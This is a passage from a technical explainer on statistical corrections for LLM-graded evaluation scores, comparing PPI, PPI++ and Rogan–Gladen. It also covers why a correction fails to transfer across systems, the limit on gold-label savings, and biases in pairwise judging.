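It starts from the people's 70%. The grader passed 78% of the main set but 76% of the calibration set, which suggests that the calibration set happened to contain slightly worse answers. The weight determines how much of that 2-point difference to add back. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. With m calibration answers and n others, the most precise choice is

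λ = g(1 − g)J / [p_cal(1 − p_cal)(1 + m/n)]

In the example this is 0.133 / 0.201, or about 0.66, and the corrected score is 70 + 0.66 × 2 = 71.3%.

The standard errors below use variance formulas from Chen and colleagues. The last column shows how many gold labels alone would give the same precision.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 70.0% | 3.2 | 200 |
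| Rogan–Gladen | 73.2% | 3.8 | about 145 |
| PPI | 72.0% | 2.7 | about 290 |
| PPI++ | 71.3% | 2.5 | about 345 |

The corrected scores differ little relative to their standard errors, so the choice of method mainly affects precision. Rogan–Gladen is less precise here than the gold labels alone because it uses the calibration set only to measure the grader's error rates, leaving out the fact that people passed 70% of that set, and then divides the random errors by J.

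In January 2026, Chen and colleagues proved that this order holds generally for yes-or-no marks when samples are large. PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as PPI, and PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. In their simulations, which had 2,000 items and about 20 to 200 gold labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

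They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders, and treated a random 10% of the human votes as gold labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, none of the intervals calculated from the graders' uncorrected marks contained the true win rate across 1,000 random splits of the data.

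PPI++ did best in this comparison, but the machine labels don't seem to have helped much. Each test had only 41 to 49 gold labels, which alone would give an interval about 25 points wide by the usual formula. The graders were poor, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46, and although a correction removes a grader's bias, it can't add information that the grader's labels lack.

### Why a correction may not transfer to another system

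Gold labels are expensive, but a PPI correction measured on one system can't be reused for others, even if the grader's error rates never change. Suppose the grader in the example marks a system with a true score of 90%. The system's measured score would be 88.7%, because the grader would wrongly reject slightly more answers than it wrongly accepts. Subtracting the old 6 points would give 82.7%, while Rogan–Gladen, using the same error rates as before, would correctly give 90%.

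But Rogan–Gladen fails if the error rates do change. Fiedler (May 2026) and Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the same formula for the resulting error:

error in corrected score = [θ × (change in q1) − (1 − θ) × (change in q0)] / J

Each change is the grader's rate on the new system minus its rate on the system in the calibration set. J comes from the calibration set. If J is 0.25, the correction multiplies the mismatch by four.

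Fiedler's test on biology questions from MMLU-Pro shows how bad this can be. Mistral Large rejected far more of Gemma 3's right answers than of Qwen 2.5's, so it put the wrong model ahead (see the fourth section). Fiedler's first correction in the table used gold labels for Qwen's answers only.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | – |
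| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with each model's own gold labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction treated most of Gemma's rejected answers as real mistakes, because the grader had rejected almost none of Qwen's correct answers. The correction put Gemma's true score at 24%, but it was actually 77%. With a second grader, Gemma 4, the corrected lead was −21.8.

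A shared Rogan–Gladen correction could not have put Gemma ahead. When both systems have the same estimated error rates, the corrected gap is the measured gap divided by J. If J is positive, this enlarges the gap but keeps the same system ahead. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has the same problem. When it is used to estimate one system's score from another's calibration set, its weight must be 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen.

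With the same total number of gold labels split between the two models, PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated the lead. It overestimated by a similar amount with both graders, so the calibration questions probably suited Gemma better than the other questions did. Even when the gold labels come from the system being evaluated, the estimate still has sampling error, particularly when the grader is too poor to reduce it.

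Checking whether J differs between systems helps but is not enough. On mathematics questions, the difference in Mistral Large's J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still turned a virtual tie into an 8.9-point lead for Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

Self-preference is an especially damaging kind of mismatch. Suppose two systems, one related to the example's grader and one unrelated, both have a true score of 70%. The grader accepts 50% of the related system's wrong answers but only 32% of the unrelated system's, so their measured scores are 81.5% and 76%. If the researcher measures the grader's error rates on the unrelated system and uses them to correct both scores, the results are 78.7% and 70%. The correction increases the related system's unfair lead from 5.5 points to 8.7.

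With gold labels for the relative's own answers, either Rogan–Gladen or PPI would give about 70%. The calibration set therefore has to contain outputs from the system being evaluated. Comparing ten systems requires ten such sets, and a new version of a system also needs new gold labels.

A grader without self-preference can cause the same problem if systems produce different kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, where models judge whether AI agents have completed tasks on websites. Three graders recognised 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18 to 48% among the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave results between 9.7 points too high and 18.6 points too low.

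Ameur and colleagues simulated one possible fix, which is to measure the grader's errors separately for each kind of output. They used 48 combinations of length, type of task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, 20% of the outputs fell into combinations with too few labels to measure the errors, and the corrected score was off by 7.7 points on average. Having people label a random 12% of the evaluated agent's own outputs reduced the average error to about 2 points.

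### At best, half the gold labels

The number of gold labels a grader can save depends on the correlation, ρ, between its marks and the gold labels. With unlimited machine labels, PPI++ can save at most a share ρ² of the gold labels. In the worked example ρ² is 0.46, so adding machine labels to 200 gold labels can make the estimate at most as precise as one from 200 / (1 − 0.46), or about 370, gold labels alone. With 2,000 machine labels, it is as precise as one from 345 gold labels.

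Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ if it has only these yes-or-no labels from random samples. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the grader's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's true score. Using such a grader can therefore save at most half the gold labels, which is the limit mentioned in the fifth section.

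To see where the half comes from, suppose someone has to guess whether each answer is right and can see only the grader's mark. Following the grader fails at least 1 − θ of the time, because the grader is no more accurate than the system. Always guessing "right" fails exactly 1 − θ of the time. Always guessing "wrong", or the opposite of the grader's mark, does no better because the system and the grader are both right at least half the time. The grader's marks therefore can't reduce the guesser's error rate below 1 − θ.

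Suppose a share u of the answers with a particular mark are right. The remaining variance among them is u(1 − u), and the best guess is wrong for a share equal to the smaller of u and 1 − u. The larger is at least one half, so the variance is at least half the guesser's error rate. Over all the answers, that error rate is at least 1 − θ, so the remaining variance is at least (1 − θ)/2. Without the grader, the variance is θ(1 − θ), which is less than 1 − θ, so the grader can remove at most half of it. The number of gold labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the remaining variance.

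A grader's rate of agreement with the gold labels can't show how close it comes to this limit. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three graders each agree with the gold labels on 90% of the answers.

| The grader's 100 mistakes | Largest possible saving in gold labels |
|---|---|
| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0% |
| It accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones | 20% |
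| It rejects 100 right answers and catches every wrong one | 44% |

The first grader passes every answer, so its marks carry no information. The last grader is much more useful because it narrows the search for mistakes to 200 answers.

In practice, machine labels usually reduce the number of gold labels needed by well under half. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several graders on MMLU and MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, adding GPT-4's marks helped almost as much as doubling the number of gold labels for some models, and less for the others. On MMLU the gain was often much smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier applications of PPI, in which the gain was rarely more than 50%.

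Replacing yes-or-no marks with probabilities helped a little. When the grader, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability that each answer was right, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the grader.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when the evaluated system is much weaker than the grader, or when researchers have enough data to train a specialised grader. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. In the worked example, the grader is wrong on 13% of answers and the system on 30%, so the limit is about 4.6. The gain is at most 1.9, so a more accurate grader raises the limit but doesn't guarantee a large gain.

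The proof also assumes that people label a uniform random sample. A researcher could instead label more of the outputs whose correctness is hardest to predict and weight the labels suitably, but this may not help much. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the estimate from uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the estimate from the ideal allocation.

### Working with very few gold labels

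Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested PPI++ on a product search benchmark with only 30 human-labelled queries. The score was the share of relevant products among the top four results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give alone. The machine labels cost 946 dollars, but labelling only 3,000 queries would have cost about 47 dollars and gave almost the same standard error. Beyond roughly 100 machine labels per gold label, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold set.

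A very small calibration set also makes it hard to estimate the best weight for PPI++. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, proposes a minimum of 15 human labels, and the accompanying software does not report a result with fewer. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The grader in the worked example is just above the 0.4 threshold.

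Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for researchers labelling until the result looks decisive, which a tight budget may tempt them to do. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and recalculated a nominal 95% interval after every output, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true score at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A method designed for repeated checking achieved this in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

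Errors in the gold labels also carry over into all three corrections. If 6 of the 140 answers that people passed in the worked example were wrong, the PPI estimate would be 3 points too high, however good the grader was. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this if the annotators' own error rates are known. The method assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent of the grader's, which is unlikely if they saw the grader's marks first.

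### Replacing gold labels with assumptions

Without gold labels or any assumption about the grader, a 78% pass rate is consistent with any true score from 0 to 100%, because the grader's marks might be unrelated to the truth. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Using more graders or repeating the prompts doesn't narrow the range. Assuming that right answers are at least as likely to pass as wrong ones doesn't narrow it either, because a grader could still pass both at the same rate.

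Minimum values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity do narrow the range. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, then

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

Suppose the researcher in the worked example has no gold labels but is confident that the grader's sensitivity is at least 0.9 and its specificity at least 0.6. The true score must then be between 63% and 87%. It is 87% if the grader rejects 10% of right answers and passes no wrong ones, and 63% if it passes every right answer and 40% of wrong ones. More machine labels won't narrow this range, because it depends on how much the researcher knows about the grader.

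Known ranges for the grader's error rates can also supplement a small gold set. In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) proposed choosing the true score and grader error rates that make the observed labels most probable, with the error rates limited to a range set in advance. Without the ranges, the method was about as accurate as PPI++ in simulations. With correct ranges, it was clearly more accurate, especially when the gold set was small or the grader was poor.

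The potential gain is large because much of the uncertainty in a correction comes from estimating the grader's error rates. If the researcher in the worked example knew those rates exactly, the 2,000 machine labels alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points, the same as about 980 gold labels would give. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it covers only methods with no outside knowledge of the grader.

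The method replaces the missing labels with an assumption that the grader's true error rates on this system lie inside the ranges. If the ranges come from another task or an older system, self-preference can make that assumption false. In simulations with 50 gold labels, Shen and colleagues found that narrow ranges centred far from the true rates could make the method less accurate than PPI++, while wider ranges were safer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly warns that a statistical test that assumes limits on a grader's error rates may produce more false positives than it should if the true rates exceed those limits.

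With three or more graders, a researcher can instead assume that the graders' errors are independent and estimate their accuracy from how often they agree, as label models do. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error in the estimated score rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the graders' errors became more dependent. When people labelled a random 10% of the outputs, the average error stayed below 1 point.

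Comparisons between pairs of answers have a further problem. Many graders prefer elaborate answers, and researchers often try to remove this bias by adding it to a statistical model of the grader's choices. In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that such comparisons can't separate the bias from quality. The model they examined is

log-odds that the grader prefers A to B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B)

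where c is the strength of the bias. (The full model also allows for the order of the answers, which researchers can measure by swapping them.) Suppose A is elaborate, B is plain, and the grader chooses A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. A might be better by 1 with an unbiased grader. The answers might be equally good, with a bias of 1, or A might be worse by 1, with a bias of 2. Adding more answers doesn't help, because the model can always raise the quality of every elaborate answer and lower c by the same amount without changing any prediction.

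Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real graders. Every value of c fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The software still outputs a corrected score because its starting assumption is that quality is unrelated to elaboration. In their tests, the correction helped when this assumption was roughly true and did harm once the correlation between the two passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. It improved results on LLMBar, which includes attractive but wrong answers, and worsened them on SummEval and Nectar.

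Xu and colleagues offer two ways to replace the assumption with evidence. One is to have people label a few answers and use the correction only if it brings the grader's ranking closer to the human ranking. With at least ten labelled answers, this check never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 trials, although the study's sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

The other method is to show the grader the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one. Since the quality is the same, a consistent preference for one version measures the bias directly. This needs no gold labels, but it assumes that the rewriting changes only the presentation, and it measures only the bias that the researcher thought to test.
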